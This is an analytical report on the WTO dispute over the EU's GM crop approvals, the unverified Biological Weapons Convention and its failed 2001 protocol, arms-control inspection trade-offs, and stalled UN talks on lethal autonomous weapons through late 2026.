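The EU "categorically denied" that a moratorium existed, according to USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, and argued that each delay had its own explanation, such as a request for more data. The panel found that a moratorium had existed from June 1999 to August 2003 and had caused undue delay. It also found undue delay for 24 of the 27 individual products. But according to InforMEA, the panel treated the moratorium as a decision about how to run the approval procedure, not as a safety measure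 in its own right. The EU therefore did not need a risk assessment to justify it, and the complainants' claims that it was unscientific failed.

### Austria's bans on maize

The panel ruled against all nine national bans, imposed by six countries. Austria's ban on MON 810, an insect-resistant maize, shows the panel's reasoning. Austria relied on laboratory studies published after the EU's original assessment. In one, monarch butterfly caterpillars ate pollen from a different variety of insect-resistant maize. In another, lacewings, which are insects that prey on pests, consumed the maize's toxin in a liquid. A third gave lacewings prey raised on such maize and found a difference in their death rate, but the researchers could not yet tell whether the result would hold in a field. The panel concluded that Austria had no risk assessment because it had shown possible harms without evaluating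 how likely they were.

Austria could not rely on the rule for provisional measures either. The panel reasoned that since the EU's scientific committee had assessed these crops, there must have been enough evidence to do so. Howse and Horn, in *European Communities*, object that scientists usually discover the gaps in their evidence by attempting an assessment. Under the panel's approach, a government could act on those gaps only if nobody had attempted an assessment.

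In October 2008, in a further round of the hormones dispute, the Appellate Body took a view closer to theirs. It held that a government may act provisionally when new evidence from a qualified source casts doubt on an earlier assessment. Some of the bans might have survived this test. Howse and Horn cite an analysis by the lawyer Antonia Eliason, who found that the new studies provided little evidence against one maize, T25, but raised more serious doubts about the assessment of another, Bt-176. The EU had not appealed the 2006 ruling, so the Appellate Body never reviewed it.

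### What the panel did not decide

The panel did not examine whether GM products are safe or "like" conventional ones, as *From 800 pages to 1* (2006), a summary of its interim findings, points out. It also left open whether the EU was entitled to require approval before sale, a right the complainants had not disputed. The biotechnology trade group EuropaBio and the Oakland Institute's *Summary of the conclusions and recommendations*, written by critics of GM crops, both said that countries could still regulate these products strictly.

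Argentina argued that the EU treated imported GM crops worse than similar conventional crops grown in Europe. The panel rejected this because Argentina had not shown that the difference in treatment depended on where a crop came from. European GM crops faced the same delays, and the EU might have thought GM crops were less safe.

The EU had also asked the panel to read the WTO's rules in light of the Cartagena Protocol. For example, the Protocol lets an importer ask for more information and take longer than the normal 270 days to decide, which might help define an undue delay. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, anyone interpreting a treaty must consider other rules "applicable in the relations between the parties". The panel took "the parties" to mean every WTO member, but the United States had not signed the Protocol, and Canada and Argentina had signed but not ratified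 it. The panel thought no state would agree to have its treaty rights reinterpreted through rules it had chosen not to accept.

On this reading, if even one WTO member has not joined an environmental treaty, a panel need not consider the treaty when interpreting WTO law, though it may choose to consult it as it would a dictionary. Howse and Horn argue that the phrase could mean just the parties to the dispute. Even then, the Protocol would not have bound these complainants, since none had ratified it. Their stronger point is that the EU was asking the panel to consider the Protocol, not to let it override WTO rules. The panel replied that it had looked at the provisions and did not find it "necessary or appropriate" to rely on them. It also declined to decide whether the precautionary principle had become part of general international law.

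### Imports without planting

The EU missed its deadline to comply, and in January 2008 the United States asked for permission to retaliate. They then suspended the arbitration over how much retaliation to allow, and their case is still open. Canada settled in July 2009 in return for regular talks on biotechnology, according to the European Commission's *Commission Press Release (IP/09/1142), 15 July 2009*. Argentina settled in March 2010 and agreed to twice-yearly meetings, according to ISAAA's *EU and Argentina Settle WTO Case on GMOs* (2010).

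By December 2010 the EU had authorised 34 GM products since the panel's creation, but the United States complained that it had authorised none since August (WTO, 2010). They have had much the same exchange ever since. In USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026), American officials again objected to "undue delays" and counted two approvals so far that year. The EU answers that the ruling does not cover its approval system.

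EU governments vote on each product and usually reach no qualified majority for or against it. The official result is "no opinion", which leaves the decision to the European Commission. *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports several such votes on maize and soybeans that summer. The Commission then approved the products from the first set of votes. National ministers can thus let in the feed their livestock farmers need without voting for it.

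Almost all these approvals are for imports, and governments conceded much less on planting. In 2008 the Commission made Austria lift its bans on importing and processing MON 810 and T25, but Austria kept its ban on growing them. After the WTO ruling, France banned the planting of MON 810 in 2008 and Germany banned it in 2009.

In 2015 the EU gave its members an explicit right to opt out of growing an approved GM crop. Members may cite land use, farm policy or economic effects, but may not contradict the EU's safety assessment. Seventeen countries, and regions of two more, opted out within months. The panel's reasoning may help them defend the opt-outs at the WTO. It had held that where a rule has both a safety purpose and another independent purpose, the two can count as separate measures, and only the safety measure needs a risk assessment. Howse and Horn point out that, oddly, this makes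 a ban on non-kosher meat look easier to defend than a ban on meat that a government believes is poisonous. The opt-out does not restrict grain imports, so exporters have had little reason to challenge it.

### Protectionism or acceptable risk

The United States said the case was about protectionism and bad procedure. It asked only for what USTR called a "scientific, timely, rules-based review", and noted that the EU's own scientific committees had found many of the products safe. The ruling supports the complaint about procedure. EU governments had stopped applying their own approval law while denying it. If that were allowed, WTO members could hardly rely on any approval system.

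The charge of protectionism has less support. The panel found no evidence that the EU discriminated by origin, and T25 was developed by a German company. European maize growers gained from weaker competition, but European livestock farmers paid more for feed. It is also hard to tell how much the case sped up approvals. The EU resumed them in May 2004, more than two years before the ruling. Its new labelling and tracing rules, which the blocking governments had demanded, had taken effect a month earlier. The threat of losing may have led the EU to resume approvals sooner.

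Howse and Horn doubt that trade tribunals can decide questions that governments think only politics can legitimately settle, and ask what would happen if the WTO had to rule on the safety of nuclear power. The planting bans support their doubt. Governments that had lost on the evidence kept their bans, others adopted new ones, and the EU eventually changed its law to allow bans on other grounds. But the panel never tried to set an acceptable level of risk, which the WTO's rules leave to each government. It ruled on whether governments had done the work those rules require. The ruling also seems to have had some effect on imports, where the EU had more to lose from a trade conflict.

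### Gene-edited plants

The EU has since moved towards the American approach for one group of gene-edited plants, without a tribunal requiring it. With tools such as CRISPR, breeders can make small, targeted changes to a plant's own genes without adding any from another species. The EU's highest court ruled in 2018 that the law on GM organisms also covered these plants. European breeders feared losing the market to countries with lighter rules.

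On 17 June 2026 the European Parliament approved a regulation that divides plants made with new genomic techniques into two categories (European Parliament, *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture*, 2026). Once officials verify that a plant has only a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced, they will treat it like an ordinary plant. Plants with more extensive changes stay under the existing GM rules. The regulation also applies to imports, starting two years after it enters into force.

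This is close to the question American regulators asked in 1992, but the EU has not applied it to the crops in the WTO case. Plants edited to tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticides cannot enter the lighter category. The reform also does not cover gene-edited farm animals or microorganisms (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, 2026). Opponents quoted in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) said that Parliament had failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders.

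## Biological weapons and a ban without inspections

Governments agreed fairly quickly that nobody should use disease as a weapon, whereas they argued for decades over GM maize. The Biological Weapons Convention, the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons, opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. More than 180 states have joined, but it has been hard to find out whether they comply.

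Parties promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", or equipment to deliver them as weapons. The ban therefore depends on intent. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb, and the anthrax looks the same in both cases.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, and his advisers thought they were of little use to a country with nuclear weapons, so the United States seemed to lose little by agreeing to a ban, even if nobody could check it. The Soviet Union would not accept inspectors on its territory. Under the treaty, a government that suspects a violation can consult the other parties or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

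### The Soviet programme

After signing the ban, the Soviet Union expanded its weapons programme, partly in institutes that claimed to do civilian research. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. American officials suspected the truth but had no right to visit the site. President Yeltsin admitted to the programme only in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Ward, who was deputy head of the American delegation in the talks that followed, reports in *The BWC Protocol* (2004) that Russian diplomats went back to the story about meat even after this admission.

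A large violation had thus gone on for almost two decades. Detection took so long that the threat of retaliation could hardly have deterred cheating.

### From 21 measures to a draft protocol

In 1991 most parties wanted to negotiate a system of checks. The United States thought no international body could verify the ban and agreed only to a technical study. For that study, the Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts met four times in 1992 and 1993 and examined 21 measures, including satellite surveillance, monitoring of scientific publications, interviews, sampling and medical examinations. Its *Report* (1993) concluded that no single measure could reliably separate permitted from prohibited work, but that some combinations could help.

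The Clinton administration shared the doubts about verification but thought that more openness might still deter violations. In September 1994 the parties set up a group to negotiate a legally binding protocol. To get consensus on the group's mandate, they included subjects that different governments wanted. Western countries wanted measures on compliance, Russia wanted definitions of the Convention's terms, and developing countries wanted more trade and cooperation in biotechnology, which the Convention also promises.

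By the spring of 2001 the group had a 343-page draft with many brackets around disputed wording. On 30 March its Hungarian chairman, Tibor Tóth, offered a shorter compromise text. The table is based on a comparison in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* by Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), three British academics who supported the protocol.

| Task | Convention alone | With the draft protocol |
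|---|---|---|
| Declaring relevant sites and activities | Voluntary reports, often missing or incomplete | Mandatory declarations, with measures to make states submit them |
| Checking declarations | None | Analysis by a permanent staff and visits to randomly selected declared sites |
| Resolving doubts about a declaration | No set procedure | Written questions, then a meeting, then a visit if necessary |
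| Investigating a suspected violation | Consultations or a complaint to the Security Council | Challenge investigations at a facility or in the field, for example after a suspicious outbreak |

### The American rejection

On 23 and 24 July 2001, governments speaking for more than 50 of the roughly 55 states in the talks backed Tóth's text as the basis for a final decision. The next day the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, said the United States could not support it "even with changes". In his speech, published by International Information Programs as *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would "Not Achieve its Objectives"* (2001), he gave three main reasons: the protocol would rarely catch a cheat, would expose company secrets, and would expose American work on defences against biological weapons.

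On detection, Mahley said that the United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of sites capable of weapons work. States would declare only a few of their sites, and inspectors would visit only a few of those. Suppose a country has 5,000 capable sites, declares 50, and receives five visits a year. A weapons project placed at random has a one in 1,000 chance of a visit each year, and a government that puts it at an undeclared site faces no routine visits. Most visits would also be to countries with large biotechnology industries, and Mahley considered those countries the least likely to cheat.

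Pearson and his co-authors replied that the declared sites would not be a random sample, since negotiators had chosen the categories for their relevance to weapons. If a project in the example needed one of the 50 declared sites, that site would have a 10% chance of being visited each year, or 41% over five years. Challenge investigations could also reach undeclared sites. Pearson and his co-authors thought the right comparison was with the Convention alone, which provides for no visits of any kind.

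The two sides partly had different kinds of programme in mind. The Soviet programme had large plants and thousands of staff, which would have been hard to explain to inspectors. But Ward points out that a single room of ordinary equipment can produce enough germs for a devastating attack, and that a government can keep starter cultures and take over a legitimate factory when it needs more. Inspectors who visited the factory a month before the takeover would find nothing wrong. The protocol would probably have made a large programme riskier but done little against a small one.

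Two trial inspections during the technical study provide some evidence on whether inspections would expose company secrets. The Netherlands and Canada jointly held one at a large vaccine plant, and Britain held one at a pharmaceutical pilot plant. All three governments reported that the inspectors' access had not compromised commercial confidentiality. Mahley worried that less friendly visitors could infer a firm's market from its production capacity, or its methods from the layout of its equipment. A firm that covered things up to protect its secrets might also look guilty. The trials suggest that inspectors and firms could manage the risk, but they don't fully answer these concerns, because the governments that ran them wanted the system to work.

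The objection about biodefence is harder to dismiss. To prepare for an attack, scientists study how an enemy might make and spread a disease, so a full declaration could show an enemy where the defences are weak. Mahley argued that broad declarations would reveal too much, while narrow ones would leave gaps in which a violator could hide. But Pearson and his co-authors list working papers from 1998 and 1999 in which the United States itself proposed wording for biodefence declarations. In September 2001 *The New York Times* reported that American agencies had secretly tested a model of a Soviet germ bomblet and built a small germ factory from commercially available parts. Officials called this work defensive, but other governments could reasonably have wanted a way to check, since they would have been alarmed to find the same work in Russia.

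### Would the protocol have passed anyway?

Pearson and his co-authors called the rejection a huge mistake. The United States had asked for on-site measures in 1994, and in 1998 it joined 28 other countries in endorsing declarations, visits and investigations. The Acronym Institute (2001) reported that the talks ended in the early hours of 18 August 2001, when delegates could not agree even on a final report.

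Ward believes that the talks would have failed even without the American speech. Russia wanted to define legitimate quantities of each germ, so that a site holding less would be presumed innocent. It also opposed investigations of suspicious outbreaks, such as the one in Sverdlovsk. Ward suspected that Russia was protecting a continuing programme. Iran, India, Pakistan and China wanted an independent panel to overrule governments that refused to export biological equipment. They also demanded an end to the Australia Group, an informal club whose members coordinate export controls. Pakistan wanted a right to refuse an investigation on grounds of national security. In May 2001 several of these countries asked to go back to the old bracketed draft.

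Ward had helped represent a government that others blamed for the failure, but the demands he describes were on the record. He can't show that every government would have kept insisting on them. By his own account, the chairmen of the earlier talks on chemical weapons and nuclear testing had also imposed compromise texts, and critics had accepted them after winning further concessions. Because the United States rejected Tóth's text, nobody found out whether its critics would do the same.

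### Why chemical weapons have inspectors

Supporters of the protocol modelled much of it on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997. Its members declare their stockpiles and relevant factories to an organisation in The Hague, which sends inspectors to check. In 2023 the inspectors confirmed the destruction of the last declared stockpile, in the United States.

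Chemical weapons are easier to inspect than biological ones for several reasons. An army needs tonnes of nerve agent, whereas a few kilograms of a biological agent could sicken or kill many thousands of people. Chemical stockpiles also take time to build and are hard to hide, while germs multiply within days. According to Mahley, only a limited number of plants can produce the main chemical ingredients economically, and those plants have recognisable equipment because the ingredients are toxic and corrosive. States could therefore declare all such plants, and an undeclared one would be suspicious in itself. In biology, by contrast, almost any sizeable laboratory or brewery-like factory has some capacity for weapons work.

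American chemical manufacturers supported the Chemical Weapons Convention, but drug companies opposed routine visits under the biological protocol. A rival could gain more from seeing a drug maker's microbes and production methods than from seeing a bulk chemical plant.

Even so, chemical inspections have not stopped every violation. Inspectors have been most effective at overseeing disarmament when governments had already decided to disarm. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, declared a stockpile and let inspectors supervise its destruction, but investigators later found that its forces had carried out further chemical attacks. No member has used the treaty's procedure for a surprise challenge inspection.

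### The trade-off between transparency and security

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains how Mahley could be right that inspections would both miss cheats and reveal too much. The two political scientists start by asking why rivals build expensive weapons when they should be able to agree on the concessions that an arms race would win and save the money. Fear of cheating does not fully explain this, because a state could prove its compliance by letting the other side inspect.

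In one model of arms control, one state can arm in secret, and its rival can respond by arming or attacking. A deal offers the first state concessions for staying unarmed. That state will comply only if the rival is likely enough to catch it cheating, which sets a minimum level of monitoring. This minimum is higher if the state could arm quickly or would gain a lot by doing so. But inspectors may learn where the state's other weapons are and how to destroy them. Beyond some level of access, the rival would rather exploit that knowledge than keep the deal, so monitoring also has a maximum level.

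Two states can make a deal without inspections if spies and satellites can detect enough cheating to deter it. Otherwise, they need a level of access that is enough to deter cheating but still safe for the inspected state, and such a level may not exist. Suppose it takes a 60% chance of detection to deter cheating. A deal is possible if the state can safely allow enough access for a 75% chance, but not if it can safely allow only enough for 40%.

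The model also implies that if inspections revealed cheating and nothing else, the two states could always find a deal, even if cheating were very tempting and the rival slow to respond. With perfect monitoring, the rival would see the cheating at once and be no worse off than if the cheater had armed without a deal. Both states would also save money for as long as the deal lasted.

Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and was hard to hide from spies and newspapers. They could not agree limits on armies or aircraft, which would have required inspections. Allied inspectors had successfully supervised German disarmament, but Britain did not want inspectors on its own territory. The Admiralty feared they would reveal the "bareness of the cupboard", as its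 political head described its depleted stocks.

In the 1980s the United States proposed that inspectors looking for medium-range nuclear missiles should be able to go anywhere at any time, but it later realised that it could not accept such inspections itself. Negotiators settled on narrower inspections, including a sensor at a missile plant that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had also concluded that their generals were mostly hiding waste and incompetence. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987.

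In the third case, Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and was helping his opponents. On tapes captured later, Saddam and his officials discussed whether inspections threatened the regime. American leaders took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

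This is good evidence that governments worry about what inspectors might see, but it doesn't show how often that worry decides the outcome. The arms races in the three cases account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the spending a better inspection system would have prevented. Coe and Vaynman conclude that there would have been no war in Iraq without the trade-off. Their conclusion assumes that the United States would have settled for verified disarmament, even though it was trying to overthrow Saddam.

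The model also assumes that rivals can divide the gains from a deal, so it leaves out the long contests over terms that Fearon describes. Weisiger's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (2024) considers an earlier question, whether adversaries are willing to negotiate at all.

Biological weapons challenge another of the model's assumptions, that enough access will always reveal cheating. Mahley said that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not have given useful, accurate or complete information. If he was right, a state could reveal all its secrets and still fail to prove that it was complying. Coe and Vaynman count a deal as successful only if nobody arms, so the Soviet violation of the 1972 Convention fits their argument. But their model is less able to explain why governments signed the convention without adequate monitoring.

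### The talks since 2022

The parties did not return to verification for two decades. In *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination*, Dando and Whitby (2025) find it hard not to see those years as wasted. In 2022 the parties set up a working group on strengthening the Convention, with verification as one of its seven subjects. The group, which decides by consensus, did not finish in December 2025 as its chairman had hoped. Russia then blocked the agenda of the parties' annual meeting.

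By the end of August 2026, delegates had provisionally agreed 93.5% of the draft report, according to Richard Guthrie's daily reports, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026). None of this counts unless they agree on the rest. The draft would create one body to review scientific developments and another to organise international assistance. On verification, it would only set up another group to discuss possible measures, so there would be no inspectors even if delegates agreed on the whole draft.

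Some of the remaining disputes date from the 1990s. Importing countries still want to challenge refusals to export biological equipment, while exporters want the final say. The United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passage on verification, and India wanted any arrangement to apply equally to all parties. Most delegations broadly supported the draft, but Russia and Iran had objected in recent sessions. Italy's ambassador, who had presided over the 2022 conference, warned that the process might collapse without agreement.

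The group's last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026 and is due to end on 11 December. UN secretary-general António Guterres told delegates in a message that AI was making biological weapons easier to develop, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). A review conference in 2027 will decide what to do with the group's report.

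### The proposal to verify with AI

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the ban, using "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This was unexpected because the United States had rejected the protocol, and analysts including Fluegel (2025) began to consider how such a system might work.

The government published no plan. At an event in Geneva that December, Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, suggested that AI could help governments complete their yearly reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification again at the end of his speech but did not say how AI would contribute. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), by a veteran observer of the talks, criticizes the officials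 for avoiding questions about how anyone would test such a system or keep other countries' trust in it.

Some of these ideas could ease the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. The experts of 1993 considered monitoring publications and transfers of equipment, and software can now search far more of this material without anyone entering a laboratory. That would expose fewer secrets than a visit. But a small programme that publishes nothing and uses common equipment would leave little to find, and someone would still have to visit the site to check anything the software flagged.

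## Autonomous weapons and talks under a consensus rule

Governments also need consensus to make rules on lethal autonomous weapons, which can find and attack a target without a person choosing it. They have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on arms that strike indiscriminately or cause unnecessary suffering. By November 2026 about 100 governments wanted to start negotiating binding rules. The United States and Russia did not, and a week of talks in Geneva ended with an agreement to keep drafting until 2028.

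### What counts as an autonomous weapon

A soldier who steers a drone into a tank by video link has chosen the target, even if jamming cuts the link and the drone's software finishes the attack. But if he sends the drone to patrol a valley for an hour and attack any tank it recognises, he doesn't know which vehicle it will hit, or whether that vehicle will be a tank. Navies have for decades used some guns that select and fire at targets automatically, because missiles can arrive too fast for a crew to react. The definition of an autonomous weapon therefore determines which existing weapons a treaty would cover, and governments argue over it with their own arsenals in mind.

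In September 2026 the Convention's expert group agreed to describe an autonomous weapon as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. The group excluded weapons for which the person planning or carrying out the attack decides the specific target and the timing. The drone over the valley would count as an autonomous weapon, but the jammed drone probably wouldn't.

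Earlier drafts, such as the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), had required the components to be "functionally integrated". Under that wording, the legal scholar Aurel Sari explains in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have been part of the weapon, because the battery can fire without it. The group's chair thought the new wording meant much the same, but Sari disagrees. In a network where any of several sensors might spot a target and any of several launchers might fire, nobody can say in advance which equipment makes up the weapon. Governments might then have to give radars and data centres the legal review required for new weapons.

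The word "lethal" is also in dispute. A rule limited to lethal weapons might not cover a machine that only destroys power stations, and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* warned that such a rule would leave some autonomous weapons completely unregulated. In 2018 China proposed a much narrower definition, which covered only weapons that nobody could stop once they had started and that could learn to exceed what people expected of them. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a ban on it would have restricted China and other countries very little.

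### The talks from 2013 to 2025

The Convention has 128 parties and five protocols, each on one kind of weapon. A protocol binds only the states that accept it, but all the parties must agree to adopt it. They adopted the latest one in 2003, on unexploded munitions left behind after wars.

In 2013 a UN human rights investigator called for a moratorium on autonomous weapons, and that November the Convention's parties agreed to discuss them. The parties held informal expert meetings each year from 2014 to 2016, then set up a standing expert group open to all parties, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons, that people remain responsible for decisions to use them, and that governments should guard against terrorists acquiring them. Every government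 could accept the principles because none of the principles required giving up a weapon.

The group tried to go further in 2021 and failed. According to the peace research institute SIPRI, delegations, particularly India and Cuba, objected to most of the draft report, so the Belgian chair had to issue it as his own summary. India opposed a treaty and Cuba had long wanted one, which shows that governments could block a text whether they thought it too strong or too weak. The review conference that December renewed the group without telling it to negotiate.

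Supporters of a treaty then went to the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority vote but cannot bind states on such matters. The table shows the votes in the Assembly's disarmament committee, where every UN member has a seat.

| Year | Main request | For | Against | Abstaining | States voting against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A report on governments' views | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
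| 2024 | Consultations in New York | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | Finish the expert group's text "with a view to future negotiations" | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| 2026 | Advance to negotiations | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The requests became more demanding while support hardly changed. The United States voted in favour in 2023 and 2024 and has voted against since 2025. China abstained in 2026.

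Support for a treaty is weaker than these votes suggest. The 2026 resolution asked for negotiations on "an instrument", which need not be binding. Jurist, a legal news service, reported that campaigners at the conference three weeks later counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it. Some of the difference between that count and the vote comes from UN members that are not parties to the Convention.

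From 2023, the expert group's new task was to agree by consensus on the "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether it would be binding. Brazil told the group in September 2025 that 42 countries were ready to negotiate from its draft. A year later the number had passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* records that the parties' 2025 annual meeting, held in between, lasted 31 minutes. Delegates skipped the general debate.

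The group adopted its elements on 4 September 2026. According to these elements, armies should use autonomous weapons under responsible human command, limit the types of target and the area and duration of an operation, and be able to switch the weapons off where feasible. The text also includes safeguards against biased data and against operators who trust the machine too much. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) called the report "significantly watered down". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) complained that the group had restated general principles without agreeing on any prohibition.

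### The November 2026 conference

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed in October that the parties negotiate a new protocol within a year. Løvold (2026) reports in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that they wanted negotiators to build on the September elements but did not say what the protocol should prohibit. Løvold writes for a newsletter from Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. Peru's ambassador, who was due to chair the committee on the subject, suggested two years instead. The United States proposed a non-binding text on a longer timetable. The table is based on the comparison in 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report that draws on the conference documents.

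| Mandate | Product | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | Binding protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Peru's ambassador | Binding protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| United States | Non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Adopted | An instrument, legal force undecided | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

The conference opened on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and had to cancel some formal meetings. They bargained mostly in closed sessions, which *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reconstructs from drafts and conversations with delegates.

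By Thursday evening, delegates had put brackets around every operative part of the proposal for a protocol by 2028. On Friday afternoon, a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term hardly anyone could explain. Supporters of a treaty then accepted "an instrument" with binding and non-binding provisions and a presumption that it would be a protocol, but later dropped the presumption. At about two in the morning, the text read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both phrases had been removed. Under the final mandate, the expert group is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

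According to 日本時事新聞, the group must examine how existing law applies to autonomous weapons and whether governments need to codify or develop it. It must then recommend a legal form, including whether the parties should adopt the text as a binding protocol. This mandate goes slightly further than the 2023 one, because the group must now write the instrument rather than only list its elements. But the recommendation also needs consensus, so Russia or the United States can block a protocol again in 2028. The group next meets on 1 March 2027.

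The supporters' concessions make more sense given that the expert group's mandate was about to run out and a single objection to renewing it could have ended the talks under the Convention. Russia had less to lose if the talks ended, since it preferred no new rule. A diplomat on the losing side told Reuters that the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse", according to *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), a report carried by The Express Tribune.

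The supporters could also have asked for a conference on a new protocol, which Article 8 of the Convention requires the UN to convene if a majority of the parties (65) request it. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 parties that said they were ready to negotiate from the expert group's text. However, the same article requires the conference to adopt a protocol the way governments adopted the Convention itself, by consensus. A majority can therefore start negotiations against Russia's wishes but probably can't finish them, although Russia would have had to reject a complete treaty rather than a single verb to block an agreement.

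### Arguments over a binding rule

Russia argues that the laws of war already govern autonomous weapons. Those laws require attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to hold back if the expected harm to civilians is excessive. Most governments at the conference replied that the rules were written for people who make these judgements themselves. An officer who sends a drone to patrol a valley makes his judgement up to an hour before the attack, and a bus may arrive in the meantime. A binding limit on how long and how far the drone may search would keep his information reasonably current. If existing law already required such limits, Russia would lose little by writing them into a protocol, so its resistance suggests that it expects a protocol to require more than the law does now.

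The United States favours a non-binding text mainly for its flexibility. In a paper of 4 November, it said that governments could revise such a text as the technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratifications. It also argued that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Better recognition software might spare some people whom a frightened soldier would shoot, but a protocol could permit systems that protect civilians while banning harmful ones.

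The claim about speed is weaker than it looks, because the United States wanted until the end of 2029 to produce a first version and until 2031 to report to the next review conference. A protocol drafted by 2028 might take effect at about the same time if countries ratified it as quickly as the Convention's protocol on blinding lasers, which took less than three years.

India and other governments have called a binding treaty premature while governments still disagree about what an autonomous weapon is. The seven proposers answered that negotiators should settle the remaining points as they write the treaty, because another round of discussion would only repeat the last one. The September description gives negotiators a starting point, but Sari's network example shows how much it leaves unsettled. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey accepted the September report only on the understanding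 that its references to human control created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control of a weapon.

Military advantage probably matters more than any of this. The United States and Russia are among the leading developers of autonomous weapons and want a freer hand, according to the Associated Press in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026). In Ukraine, where both armies jam each other's radio links, a drone that can finish its mission without an operator is worth much more than one that can't.

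Compliance would also be difficult to check. Two drones may differ only in their software, and an army could switch from one version to the other overnight. An inspector who looked inside the drone would face much the same problem as one who finds anthrax in a laboratory and cannot tell whether it is meant for research or for a weapon. An army would also not want to show its targeting software to a rival.

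This makes it hard to classify the failure. The United States and Russia might each accept limits if they could be sure the other would keep them, in which case the obstacle is enforcement. Or each might expect to do better without limits. Then there is no rule that every state would prefer to having none, and the deadlock is a conflict of interest. Their votes are consistent with both explanations. Fear of cheating may also be why they have never bargained seriously, a possibility Fearon warned about.

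### Landmines and cluster munitions

Some observers now want to negotiate outside the Convention, as governments did twice before. In May 1996 the parties tightened the Convention's rules on landmines but could not agree to ban mines that target people. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a complete ban. Governments finished the text in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for an exception for Korea, among other changes, and stayed out when the others refused. In December, 122 states signed the treaty.

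Norway led a similar effort after a 2006 review conference refused to open negotiations on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area and leave many unexploded. Governments agreed on a treaty banning these weapons in Dublin in May 2008 and signed it that December. The treaty had 112 parties by 2026, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *CCM Political Declaration, at the occasion of the Third Review Conference* (2026). The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have joined neither treaty.

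Even so, the two treaties led to a great deal of disarmament. Parties to the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and parties to the cluster munitions treaty finished destroying their declared stockpiles in 2023. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosive remnants fell from over 9,000 in 1999 to under 4,000 in 2013. The landmine treaty was only partly responsible for this fall, because several wars had also ended and clearance teams were at work in many countries.

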